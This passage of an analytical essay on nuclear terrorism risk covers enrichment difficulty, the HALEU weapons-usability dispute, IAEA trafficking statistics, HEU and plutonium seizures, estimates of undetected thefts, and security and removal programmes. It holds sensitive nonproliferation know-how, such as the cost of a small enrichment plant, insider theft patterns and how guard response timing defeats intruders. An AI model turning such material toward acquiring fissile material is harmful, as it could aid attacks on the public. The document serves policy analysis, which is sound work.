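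In 2013 Hymans cited Iran's nuclear programme, then nearly thirty years old, as an example of how badly modern nuclear projects go. Iran nevertheless began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021 and went on to accumulate hundreds of kilograms of it. Reaching that level took 35 years partly because Iran chose to accept limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement, so the delay does not reflect technical difficulty alone.

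Hymans's broader comparison covers seventeen states that committed to building a bomb. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about seventeen years. The states that failed had a higher average income per head when they started ($5,520, against $3,773 for those that succeeded), so money does not explain the difference. Hymans argues that the early projects did better because they let scientists and engineers run their own work, whereas most of the later ones belonged to regimes in which a ruler could overrule them at will. He concludes that if so many states find a bomb this hard to build, we should doubt claims that stateless groups could easily make one.

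I would give this comparison some weight, but less than Hymans does.

 

Some of the later projects ended because the United States pressed an ally to stop or because a new government lost interest, not because the engineers were stuck. States also want an arsenal, while a terrorist group might settle for one crude device. But Iraq and Libya fell short of even that lower goal, since neither made enough HEU for one device.

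### Kemp's objection

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks the world has greatly overestimated how hard enrichment is. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. He adds that a clandestine centrifuge programme is extremely hard to detect.

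The historical record supports him well. Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) reports that he found fourteen countries that had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, finds the case persuasive and writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty states managed without outside help.

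*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million. The 9/11 Commission reported that al-Qaeda had been spending about $30 million a year before the attacks. If Kemp's figure is right, lack of money would not prevent a rich terrorist group from producing the material.

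Kemp was writing about states, and every programme in his sample had a government's backing or at least its permission. His engineers could hire openly, order parts, use national laboratories and fail for several years without risking prison. The $20 million also seems to be what a plant costs people who already know how to build one. Libya bought ready-made centrifuge technology and still failed to get a working plant. Iraq's billion dollars is not a fair comparison, because much of it went on an older and more expensive method.

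In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp explains that a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose institutions were not up to it. If Libya could not do this, most terrorist groups probably could not either, since they have to do the same work in hiding. The Islamic State is the hardest case for this view because it had money, territory and a university city in Mosul, but it held Mosul for only three years and was under air attack for most of that time.

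Hymans and Kemp largely agree that the main problem is now organisation rather than equipment, although Hymans thinks that bombs have become harder to build and Kemp that centrifuges have become easy. Their work supports the claim that non-state groups cannot make fissile material, but it suggests that the obstacles are management and skill rather than physics and industry. Management and skill are harder to measure and could change faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) warns that precision manufacturing, simulation and specialist engineering, once confined to advanced nuclear states, are becoming more accessible, partly because of automated design software.

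Export controls may therefore hinder terrorists more than governments. Jenkins notes that Kemp does not want to abolish them, because they force a state to develop its own machines and spend time fixing the problems that follow. A secret group might not survive a delay of several years that a government can absorb.

If Kemp is right that most states could enrich uranium in secret, more of them may one day hold HEU, and a terrorist group that could never run an enrichment plant might steal it from one of them.

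### Laser enrichment

Centrifuges replaced much larger enrichment plants that used far more electricity, and some specialists worry that lasers could make plants smaller still. Laser enrichment uses light that affects one isotope of uranium more than the other. These specialists fear that a laser plant might be small and efficient enough to escape notice, which would weaken both satellite surveillance and export controls designed around centrifuges.

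*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, advises scientists not to work on laser separation at all, alongside a warning against working on bioweapons (quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2023). So far the technology has been hard even for governments. The United States worked on one version from the 1970s and dropped it in 1999 without producing a commercial plant. Although a plant could fit in a small building, it would be of little use to terrorists because only a few national laboratories can make the equipment work. The nearer risks are that a state could hide such a plant, or that companies could eventually make the technology reliable enough for others to copy.

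### The dispute over HALEU

A group's inability to produce fissile material would also matter less if a material already on the market turned out to be usable in a weapon. HALEU, a fuel that many new reactor designs depend on, falls just below the 20% enrichment line, so people have usually assumed that a thief would still need an enrichment plant to make it usable in a weapon.

*The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, published in Science by Kemp, Lyman and colleagues in June 2024, challenged that assumption. Its five authors included Richard Garwin, who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, and Frank von Hippel, a co-founder of the International Panel on Fissile Materials. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024), they argued that a state or group could use HALEU in a weapon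 without enriching it further, and that the government and industry had understated the danger. They wanted several US agencies to conduct a security review before HALEU became a standard fuel. Edwin Lyman, one of the five, works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, so its summary is not an outside assessment.

In its *Open letter to Science* (2024), the American Nuclear Society, the nuclear industry's professional body, objected to the article but agreed that the subject was important and that experts should keep evaluating the risks.

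The US government replied in January 2025 through Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In a letter to Science that the NNSA (2025) also published, she neither endorsed nor dismissed the article. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability of High-Assay Low Enriched Uranium fuels* (2025), Hruby said the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a National Academies study. She added that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form.

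Hruby's answer suggests that a single threshold at 20% enrichment may be too crude, even if the article is wrong about some fuels. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) proposes changing the security rules to give the strictest protection to HALEU in large enough amounts. At present no amount gets that protection. Lyman points out that the new reactors would each need between hundreds of kilograms and tens of tonnes of HALEU. Neither this proposal nor the planned study changes the rules, and much of the physics that would settle the question is classified.

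If Lyman and his co-authors are right, terrorists would still be unable to make fissile material, but they would have reason to steal a commercial fuel that is in use at many more sites than HEU is today. The definition of fissile material as "in practice" HEU or plutonium would then be too narrow.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The argument so far depends on the physical fact that no common material can sustain a nuclear explosion. Bostrom asks what would have happened if one could. In his thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

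In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could try to keep the secret, but other physicists would make the same discovery, and he could not explain why they should stop without revealing it. Governments could ban nuclear physics and shut university departments, but the secret could still leak or a foreign laboratory could discover it. They could then try to confiscate the ingredients, but people need glass and metal, and there is too much of both to collect. The optimistic version ends with many ruined cities, informers, constant police raids and summary execution for owning forbidden materials, while in the pessimistic version civil order collapses.

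The scenario requires only a few people to want mass murder. If one person in ten million would destroy a city given the means, there would be about 800 such people in a world of eight billion. They may already exist, but almost none of them can get HEU or plutonium.

Bostrom also considers an intermediate case, in which five semi-skilled people would need a year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. He thinks civilisation might well survive that, with most cities unharmed, though a rich terrorist organisation would become much more dangerous. This case is closer to the actual debate, because people who think terrorists have the skill to build a bomb fear a similar outcome if fissile material were freely available.

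Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard". His thought experiment cannot show how hard it is, but it does show why guarding the material is possible, since a government can put guards around a few hundred buildings but not around all the glass in the world. Secrecy would not have been an adequate substitute for guards.

Most of the criticism concerns Bostrom's wider hypothesis that some future invention will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments become far better at policing and cooperation. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in that direction and noted that the heavier weapons need large support teams. This is a reasonable objection to the prediction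 that nuclear weapons will become easy to make, but it does not affect the claim that we would be in serious trouble if they did.

Other critics reject the surveillance that Bostrom discusses as a remedy. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author argues that cheap protection such as vaccines could defend people against an engineered disease without mass surveillance. Another participant replies that Bostrom is describing technologies that cause devastation by default, so his example assumes that such protection has failed. The author's argument is harder to apply to nuclear explosions, because vaccines cannot protect people from a blast.

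Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the idea of luck, which he says is notoriously hard to prove. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour, but Ćirković thinks technologies depend on one another in ways researchers could map, so societies might identify dangerous ones in advance and choose not to develop them. Szilard foresaw the danger of the bomb years in advance and tried to persuade other physicists not to publish, but the United States still had the bomb twelve years after his idea.

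## What recorded thefts and seizures show

A group that cannot make HEU or plutonium has to steal it, buy it or get it from a state. Most of the public evidence about theft and illegal sale comes from the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which governments report nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing, been offered for sale or turned up where it should not be. From 1993 to 2025 they reported 4,626 incidents, including 730 thefts and attempted thefts. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), almost 55% of the thefts, or about 400, took place during authorised transport. The material is still missing in more than 59% of those cases, or nearly 240, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

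Hardly any of this was material for a nuclear bomb. Most of the missing items are radioactive sources from industry, hospitals and laboratories, and the IAEA (2019) suggests that thieves want the devices that hold them for their resale or scrap value. The IAEA also estimates that 20 million consignments of radioactive material are shipped each year, so 400 thefts in 33 years is fewer than one reported theft per million shipments.

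Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that about 650 (14%) of 4,626 incidents involved nuclear material, which includes natural uranium and thorium as well as HEU and plutonium. Of all 4,626 incidents, the IAEA links 359 to trafficking or malicious use, considers 3,147 unconnected with either, and has too little information to judge the other 1,120. The 359 include frauds in which the seller had no nuclear material, because a fraud may still show that somebody wanted to buy it.

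Year-to-year changes in the number of reported incidents mostly reflect how governments report. The number rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents. A jump in 2006 and 2007 came from one country changing its reporting practice. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. The IAEA (2025) thought three of the 147 incidents reported in 2024 were probably trafficking.

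### About twenty cases of HEU or plutonium

By the end of 2018, the IAEA had counted 12 trafficking incidents with HEU and two with plutonium. It could not determine the intent behind four others, three with HEU and one with plutonium. In total, 18 incidents were or may have been criminal. Another 18 incidents with HEU and one with plutonium had no apparent connection to crime. These still concerned the IAEA because HEU had repeatedly turned up in scrap metal and other places outside official control.

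Bunn (2012), in *Beyond Crises*, counted about twenty cases by a different method. He began with 18 incidents between 1993 and 2007 that governments had confirmed to the IAEA and excluded three accidental losses. He then added seizures in Georgia in 2010 and Moldova in 2011, and three Russian thefts from 1992 and 1993 that Russia never confirmed to the IAEA, for a total of 20. Five of these cases involved less than a gram, and Bunn included them only because they might have been samples from larger stocks. He also wrote that the US government regards a significant number of other cases as confirmed but keeps them classified.

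The official count of trafficking incidents depends on how the IAEA defines them. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) quotes an IAEA figure of 13 incidents with HEU and three with plutonium up to 2014. The IAEA has since changed its categories and now gives a lower count for a period four years longer.

### Kilograms in the 1990s, grams since

The table lists the best-known seizures. Several of the origins are investigators' suspicions, and Russia has disputed some of them.

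| Place and year | Material | Likely origin | Seller | Buyer | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, 1992 | 1.5 kg HEU | Research plant in Podolsk | Engineer at the plant | None | Chance arrest |
| St Petersburg, 1994 | About 3 kg HEU | Fuel plant near Moscow | Three men | None known | Arrest during attempted sale |
| Munich, 1994 | 363 g plutonium | Russia | A Colombian and two Spaniards | Undercover agents | Sting |
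| Prague, 1994 | 2.7 kg HEU | Russia | Group with a Czech nuclear scientist | None known | Anonymous tip |
| Georgian border, 2003 | 170 g HEU | Russia | Armenian smuggler | None known | Border check |
| Tbilisi, 2006 | About 80 g HEU | Russia | Russian trader | Undercover agent | Sting |
| Tbilisi, 2010 | 18 g HEU | Perhaps the same stock as in 2003 | Two Armenians | Undercover agent | Sting |
| Moldova, 2011 | 4.4 g HEU | Unknown | Ring led by a retired Russian colonel | A Sudanese man, and undercover police | Sting |
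| Ebisawa case, 2022 | Samples containing plutonium | Unknown, via Myanmar | Takeshi Ebisawa | Undercover agent | Sting |

Leonid Smirnov, the engineer in the Podolsk case, took home about 1.5 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium over several months in 1992. By his own account he wanted money for household appliances, and he had not yet found a buyer. Police caught him by chance at the local railway station because he was travelling with acquaintances whom they suspected of stealing batteries.

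Luck played a part in other cases too. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* describes how German police found six grams of plutonium in a private home in Tengen in May 1994 while investigating the homeowner for counterfeiting. In the St Petersburg case, about 500 grams of the uranium was in a glass jar in someone's refrigerator.

The Munich case is harder to interpret because the buyers were undercover agents. In August 1994, German police arrested a man who had flown in from Moscow with 363 grams of plutonium in his luggage. Germany's foreign intelligence service had helped run the sting. The German parliament held an inquiry, partly because critics suspected that the agents' promise of a huge payment had drawn the plutonium to Germany. In Prague that December, Czech police found 2.7 kilograms of HEU in a car through a tip rather than a sting.

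No government has reported seizing kilograms of fissile material since 1994. In June 2003, border guards stopped Garik Dadayan, an Armenian, as he tried to take 170 grams of HEU from Georgia into Armenia. The IAEA's *Nuclear Trafficking Latest Statistics Released* lists this as the only incident with HEU or plutonium in 2003 and 2004. In 2006, Georgian police posed as buyers and arrested Oleg Khintsagov, a Russian trader who said he had two or three more kilograms at home. In another sting in 2010, they arrested two Armenians with 18 grams, and the pair named Dadayan as their supplier.

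The Moldovan ring asked $31 million for nine kilograms of uranium, or about $3.4 million a kilogram. Police seized 4.4 grams. Bunn and colleagues call this perhaps the most worrying of the recent cases, because the group was fairly well organised, a real Sudanese buyer was trying to get the material, and the ringleader escaped. The uranium also closely resembled material that police had seized in Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001, so smugglers may have had a stock of it since the 1990s. The size of any such stock is unknown. The nine-kilogram figure came from the sellers, although Moldovan officials said that members of the ring still at large had one kilogram.

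Ebisawa, whom US prosecutors describe as a leader in the Japanese yakuza, offered uranium and plutonium to an undercover agent who claimed to have a customer in the Iranian government. Ebisawa said the material belonged to an insurgent group in Myanmar. An American laboratory found weapons-grade plutonium in the samples, and he pleaded guilty in January 2025. Prosecutors did not say how much plutonium there was, and it is unclear how any reached Myanmar, which has no nuclear reactor.

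The HEU in the table totals about 7.5 kilograms, and 96% of it dates from 1992 to 1994. Bunn and colleagues write that none of the seizures reported to the IAEA involved enough material for a nuclear explosion. In 1998, however, a group of employees tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of HEU from a Russian facility, which might have been nearly enough, depending on the enrichment.

The early thefts are awkward cases for the argument that material is the main barrier. At least three times in three years, someone removed at least a kilogram of HEU from a Russian site, in one case without an accomplice or much ingenuity. The guards did not stop the thieves, who then failed to sell the uranium because they had no idea who would buy it.

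The known terrorist buyers also failed. Bunn and colleagues report that in 2002 and 2003 al-Qaeda tried to buy three objects in Saudi Arabia that it believed were Russian nuclear weapons. Members of the Islamic State reportedly spent more than a year looking for "red mercury", a mythical substance that swindlers have sold for decades as a bomb ingredient. Bunn's 2006 model uses a single probability of 0.2 for getting material on the black market. The cases suggest that this figure combines the chance that somebody steals enough material with the chance that the thief and a capable group find each other. The second chance seems to have been the smaller of the two in the early 1990s. It could change even if security at the sites stayed the same, for instance if a thief with kilograms to sell happened to know someone with ties to such a group.

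### Break-ins and attempts that left nothing to seize

A list of seizures leaves out failed thefts. In November 2007, two teams of armed men attacked Pelindaba, a South African nuclear site that stored hundreds of kilograms of HEU. One team reached the emergency control centre and shot a worker there. Bunn notes that the security force never engaged the attackers. They took no HEU, and South African officials have called the attack an ordinary burglary. No seller, buyer or plan for the uranium has been found, so the attack is evidence about how well the site was protected, not about terrorist demand.

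Evidence of terrorist interest in nuclear sites is mostly fragmentary. In 2001, the Russian general in charge of guarding nuclear weapons confirmed that terrorist teams had twice scouted storage sites. In November 2015, Belgian police discovered that Islamic State operatives linked to the Paris attacks had secretly recorded hours of video at the home of a senior official from a research centre that held HEU. Bunn and colleagues consider it possible that the operatives meant to kidnap him or his family to get the HEU. Investigators have not established the motive, and the operatives may instead have wanted to make a dirty bomb or carry out sabotage.

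The largest suspected theft dates from the mid-1960s, decades before the database began, when hundreds of kilograms of HEU appeared to be missing from the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation's plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks the plant's senior managers probably stole it for Israel, though he doubts that anybody will ever know for sure. The accounts were so poor that the shortfall could also have been waste and measurement error. If Bunn is right, a theft far larger than all the recorded seizures combined has gone unproved for sixty years. However, the recipient would have been a government, with resources and contacts that terrorists don't have.

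### Arrests in 2025 and 2026

Georgia has announced several uranium arrests in the past two years.

| Date | Arrests | What they were trading |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A Georgian and a foreigner in Batumi | Uranium for $3 million |
| October 2025 | Three Chinese citizens in Tbilisi | Two kilograms of uranium |
| February 2026 | Two foreigners in Kutaisi | Uranium and caesium-137 for $3 million |
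| October 2026 | One Georgian | Uranium-238 for $700,000 |

Reuters' *Georgia stops the sale of $3 million of uranium* (2025) quotes the security service as saying that the Batumi uranium could have been used in a deadly bomb. That claim means little unless the uranium's enrichment is known. Reuters' *Georgia arrests man over attempted $700,000 uranium sale* (2026) notes that the uranium-238 offered in the October 2026 case ordinarily could not be used on its own to make a bomb. Mining companies sell natural uranium, which is nearly the same material, for a few hundred dollars a kilogram, so the seller either did not know what he had or hoped to deceive the buyer.

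In two of the four cases, the police arrested people who were trying to buy uranium. Info9's *The State Security Service of Georgia detains three Chinese citizens in Tbilisi* (2025) says the group planned to take the uranium to China through Russia. Reuters' *Georgia arrests two foreigners trying to purchase uranium* (2026) describes a plan to buy uranium in Georgia and move it abroad. So there is some demand, but no public evidence connects these buyers to a terrorist group, and people also buy uranium because they mistakenly believe they can resell it at a profit.

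A recent plutonium case in the United States involved very little material. In October 2026 Jacob Miller pleaded guilty to importing plutonium from Russia and selling it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Massachusetts Man Pleads Guilty to Illegally Importing and Selling Plutonium From Russia* (2026). Miller ran a business that sold samples of the chemical elements to collectors. InternetUA's *Американець купував плутоній у росії та продавав його через інтернет десяткам клієнтів* (2026) reports that the plutonium came from an old Soviet smoke detector and that 67 customers in four countries bought samples for about $500 each. Smoke detectors of this kind contain so little plutonium that the IAEA counts incidents with them separately. Still, Miller was able to post plutonium to customers for more than four years before his arrest.

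The last publicly known seizure of HEU appears to be the one in Moldova in 2011. It was the fourth in ten years, after three in Georgia. If seizures had continued at that rate, the chance of none in the next fifteen years would be about one in 400, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. Either there is less stolen HEU for sale, or the police find less of it, or governments no longer announce seizures.

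### Estimating the thefts that nobody caught

The seizures would be more informative if we knew what share of all thefts they represent. Suppose that the authorities catch each theft with the same chance *q*. If they have caught *C* thefts, the number they have missed is about:

missed thefts = *C* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

With 20 thefts caught, the formula gives 5 missed if *q* is 0.8, 30 if it is 0.4 and 80 if it is 0.2. Even if *q* were known exactly, the number missed could differ from these figures by chance. When *q* is 0.4, the standard deviation is about nine thefts.

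Nobody knows *q*, because measuring it directly would require counting all thefts, including the missed ones. A second, independent way of detecting thefts would help. For example, if inventory checks at nuclear sites had caught ten thefts, and police had separately found the material from four of them, *q* for the police would be about 0.4. But in most of the known cases, the owners had not reported anything missing when the police found the material. This suggests that thefts come to light mainly when somebody tries to sell, and that a thief who kept the material or already had a trusted buyer would face much less risk.

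A single value of *q* also treats all thieves as equally likely to be caught. The IAEA describes most traffickers as opportunists with little planning, money or technical skill, though a few cases looked better organised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police catch 80% of amateur thefts and 10% of professional ones. If amateurs committed 19 of the 20 known thefts and professionals committed one, police have missed about five amateur thefts and nine professional ones, so most of the estimated missed thefts are inferred from one case. If amateurs committed all 20, the record would contain almost no information about professionals, because even if professionals had committed five thefts, police would miss all five about 59% of the time.

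The calculation also counts every seizure as a separate theft. If the uranium seized in Bulgaria, Paris and Moldova came from one stock, those three seizures represent one theft, and the two Georgian seizures linked to Dadayan may represent another. That would reduce the known thefts from 20 to 17 and lower the estimate of missed thefts in proportion. The lower estimate would not be very reassuring, because somebody would have kept stolen HEU for more than a decade while police in three countries found only samples of it.

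Stings distort the sample further. Five of the nine seizures in the table came from undercover operations, including every one since 2006. Undercover buyers meet sellers who are willing to deal with strangers, so more careful sellers are missing from the record. A country may also look like a centre of smuggling because it runs many stings, or look clean because it runs none. The buyer's offer can even prompt a crime that would not otherwise have happened, as critics said of the Munich case. And because a seller normally shows a sample first, police who arrest him at that point seize only a few grams, even if he has kilograms elsewhere. The small size of recent seizures is therefore weaker evidence that thefts were small than it seems. But stings do make the market more dangerous for real thieves and terrorists, because the other party to a deal may be an undercover officer.

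Reporting is also incomplete. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), governments report to the IAEA voluntarily and may do so late or not at all, and the IAEA leaves out any incident that the government has not confirmed. The IAEA does not publish details of individual incidents, and according to Bunn it stopped updating its public list of HEU and plutonium cases after 2008. Outside researchers tried to compile a fuller record from news and other open sources. For 2017, NTI gives their count as 171 incidents in 14 countries, including nine with nuclear material, one of which was a loss of 1.4 grams of HEU. Meyer, Lengacher and Oh, in *2019 Archive of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*, call theirs the only public database of its kind. NTI had stopped updating the database by April 2026.

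In 2012, Bunn proposed a more direct test, which he called the "Armageddon Test". A small American intelligence team would try to acquire enough nuclear material for a bomb. The team would either find a dangerous smuggling route or fail, in which case terrorists would probably fail too. This would measure the chance of a successful purchase, which matters more than the number of past thefts. But one failure would prove little, and the team's money might tempt somebody to steal material.

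### How optimists and pessimists read the record

Optimists can point out that the largest seizures are more than thirty years old, that most sellers were amateurs, and that no terrorist group has been linked to any of these cases. On this reading, the thefts of the early 1990s resulted from the Soviet collapse, and the supply ended as governments improved security at the sites.

Bunn and colleagues see the same cases as proof of failure, because each seizure involved material that had left a place where guards should have kept it. Until investigators know who took the material and how, nobody can be sure that the security gap has been closed. Rivalry between Russia, the United States and the countries where police made the seizures has prevented thorough joint investigations. The concern is well founded, since in most of the cases since 2003 the public still does not know which building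 the uranium came from.

Their case for large hidden stocks is weaker than their case for unsolved thefts. Apart from the Moldovan officials' remark about one kilogram, the evidence for a large reserve of stolen HEU consists mostly of claims by smugglers trying to make a sale, who have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Yet the optimists cannot rule out such a reserve, because thieves who had found a discreet buyer would not appear in the record.

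The more bomb-sized thefts have gone undetected, the harder it is to argue that lack of material is all that has held terrorists back. If 30 thefts have escaped notice since the early 1990s and some of them gave a capable group enough HEU for a bomb, that group has still failed to build or use one, so skill must be a serious obstacle too. If few thefts were missed, or the missed thefts involved only grams that never reached such a group, the absence of an attack is what one would expect if material were the main barrier.

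## Programmes that guard, remove and dilute the material

Governments can do little about thefts that nobody noticed, so they put most of their effort into preventing new ones. They can guard the material where it is, move it to fewer places, or make it useless for weapons. Guarding is the quickest to start, but it works only as long as somebody keeps paying for it. Removing all the HEU and plutonium from a site leaves none there to steal, however poor the site's security. Downblending dilutes HEU with uranium that contains little uranium-235. If the result is ordinary reactor fuel, a thief would need an enrichment plant to make it usable in a weapon again.

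### How physical protection works

A nuclear store usually has several layers of protection, such as a fence, a guarded zone, a locked building and a vault. Sensors detect an intruder, barriers delay him, and guards respond. Timing matters more than the strength of any one layer, because guards prevent a theft only if they arrive before the thieves get through the barriers that remain after the first alarm. If those barriers hold for 12 minutes and the guards need 8, the guards arrive with 4 minutes to spare. If the first alarm sounds later, with only 5 minutes of barriers left, the same guards arrive 3 minutes late. Good regulators therefore test the whole system with mock attacks as well as inspecting its parts.

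Employees can pass many of these layers legitimately. *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism* (Bunn, 2009) states that insiders appeared to have carried out all but one of the documented thefts of HEU or plutonium, and that the remaining thief had an insider's help. Sites therefore check the backgrounds of staff, require two people whenever anyone handles the material, and put radiation detectors at the exits. They also measure their stocks regularly, because accurate records make managers more likely to notice a loss before the police find the material. Managers seldom did so in the known cases.

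Many countries have not made these measures compulsory. NTI (2026) counts 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, of which only 26 require employees to report suspicious behaviour. According to the National Academies, 31 of the 47 with nuclear facilities in 2023 did not require drug tests, background checks and psychological checks for staff. Some sites vet their staff even though the law does not require it, and others probably neglect their legal duties. Bunn adds that pay and morale affect how likely staff are to steal, and few regulations cover either.

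Security rules are stricter for more dangerous material, which is the purpose of the Category I threshold. Bunn supports this graded approach but warns against cut-offs at which the required security drops sharply. He criticised American rules that exempted some material from protection costing millions of dollars a year once its radiation passed a set level. He considered that level far too low to deter determined thieves.

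Regulators also have to decide what kind of attack a site must withstand, known as the *design basis threat*. It might specify a certain number of armed attackers with help from one employee. Bunn thinks security good enough for Canada might fall far short in Pakistan, where he judged the threats from both outsiders and insiders to be dangerously high. In 2023, 17 of the 47 countries and areas with nuclear facilities had no rule requiring a regularly updated design basis threat.

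In Bunn's account, the risk of theft from a site depends on the material it holds, its security, and the capabilities of the people likely to attack it. A few sites where security is weak and the likely thieves are capable therefore account for most of the world's risk. Suppose, as an illustration, that 99 sites each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful theft in a year and one bad site has a 1 in 20 chance. The chance of at least one theft is 5.9%. Emptying fifty of the good sites lowers it only to 5.5%, while emptying the bad one lowers it to 1%. The actual benefit of emptying the bad site would be smaller, because some of the thieves who would have chosen it would try another.

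Poorly protected sites are hard to identify. Bunn reported in 2009 that no country or institution had a full picture of how well each site in the world was protected, because governments keep the details secret even from their allies. Pakistan feared that the United States might try to seize its weapons, so it neither let American experts visit its nuclear sites nor told them where the sites were. The Americans could offer only general advice and equipment, which the Pakistanis suspected was bugged. Removing material avoids some of this problem, because an outside government that pays to empty a building does not need to know exactly how well it was guarded.

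### Securing the Soviet stock

The largest programmes began with the break-up of the Soviet Union, which left nuclear weapons in four new countries and HEU and plutonium in many more buildings. In November 1991 the US Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Annual spending stayed near that level for most of the next twenty years and totalled roughly $8 billion. The Department of Energy paid for much of the work on HEU and plutonium from its own budget.

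The Nunn-Lugar programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus send all their nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. The Pentagon also credits it with deactivating more than 7,600 warheads. These results concern stolen or misused military weapons more than improvised devices. Less visible work protected fissile material directly, through new fences, locks, cameras, exit detectors and computerised accounts. Bunn says the worst failings of the 1990s, such as large holes in fences and exits without detectors, had generally been fixed by 2009. He still counted Russia among the three greatest risks of theft, along with Pakistan and the world's HEU-fuelled research reactors, because of corruption and the large number of Russian buildings containing fissile material.

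Project Sapphire removed the entire stock of about 600 kilograms of HEU that Kazakhstan had inherited at a metal plant in the east of the country. Kazakhstan asked for American help, and in the autumn of 1994 a team from the United States packed the uranium. Military aircraft then flew it to America for storage and later downblending. Kazakhstan received about $25 million in money and goods as compensation, or roughly $40,000 a kilogram.

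The biggest programme by far was a commercial deal, signed in February 1993, in which Russia agreed to downblend 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled warheads and sell the resulting fuel to the United States. The last shipment arrived in December 2013. The uranium was enough for about 20,000 warheads, and for much of the period the fuel supplied around a tenth of American electricity. Russia earned roughly $17 billion, most of it ultimately from power companies that needed fuel anyway, so the deal cost taxpayers little. Without it, if everything else had stayed the same, the world would have about 1,740 tonnes of HEU today instead of 1,240.

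It is harder to determine how much this reduced the risk of theft. Uranium inside assembled warheads was probably among the best-guarded material in Russia, and dismantling the warheads, shipping the metal and diluting it all created opportunities for theft. However, Russia was going to dismantle many of those warheads anyway, and would otherwise have stored hundreds of tonnes of loose HEU for decades. The sales also brought money to nuclear towns whose workers had gone unpaid, which may have done more than new locks to prevent thefts like Smirnov's at Podolsk.

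Plutonium proved much harder to dispose of than HEU because it cannot be made harmless by mixing it with another common form of the same element. The usual choices are to burn it in a reactor, which leaves the remainder in highly radioactive spent fuel, or to mix it with other substances and bury it. In an agreement signed in 2000 and revised in 2010, Russia and the United States each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium from their weapon programmes, and both planned to use it as reactor fuel. The United States spent billions of dollars on a fuel plant in South Carolina, abandoned it in 2018, and turned to dilution and burial. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, has been fuelling its breeder reactors with civil plutonium instead of the weapons-grade material.

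### Clearing research reactors and whole countries

During the Cold War, both superpowers exported research reactors that ran on HEU. This left universities and laboratories in dozens of countries with small amounts of it, often with little security. Since 1978 the United States has paid for the development of less enriched fuels that let such reactors keep working. Bunn and colleagues reported that 65 reactors had switched to these fuels and well over 100 had closed by March 2016. In many cases, persuading owners that they no longer needed an old reactor was probably the cheapest way to secure it.

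A related set of programmes took fresh and used HEU fuel back to the country that had supplied it, usually Russia or the United States. In total, the National Academies report, these efforts removed more than 7,000 kilograms of weapons-usable material from over 100 facilities. With the removal of Nigeria's HEU in 2018, they count 32 countries plus Taiwan that had eliminated all such material. Their dated list, which they take from a 2019 Harvard report, has one country fewer:

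| Period | Number cleared | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 8 | Iraq, Colombia, Spain, Denmark, Thailand, Slovenia, Brazil, Philippines |
| 2000–2004 | 0 | |
| 2005–2008 | 4 | Greece, South Korea, Latvia, Bulgaria |
| 2009–2012 | 9 | Libya, Romania, Taiwan, Chile, Serbia, Mexico, Ukraine, Sweden, Austria |
| 2013–2016 | 9 | Czech Republic, Vietnam, Hungary, Jamaica, Uzbekistan, Georgia, Argentina, Indonesia, Poland |
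| 2017–2018 | 2 | Ghana, Nigeria |

The 7,000 kilograms amount to less than 0.6% of the world's HEU, and far less than the purchase from Russia. But a university reactor was a more promising target for a thief than a warhead store. Bunn and colleagues report that by 2016, every site in a non-nuclear-weapon state with enough high-quality HEU for the simplest kind of terrorist bomb had either been cleared of the material or received substantial security upgrades. This may be the most relevant result of any of the programmes.

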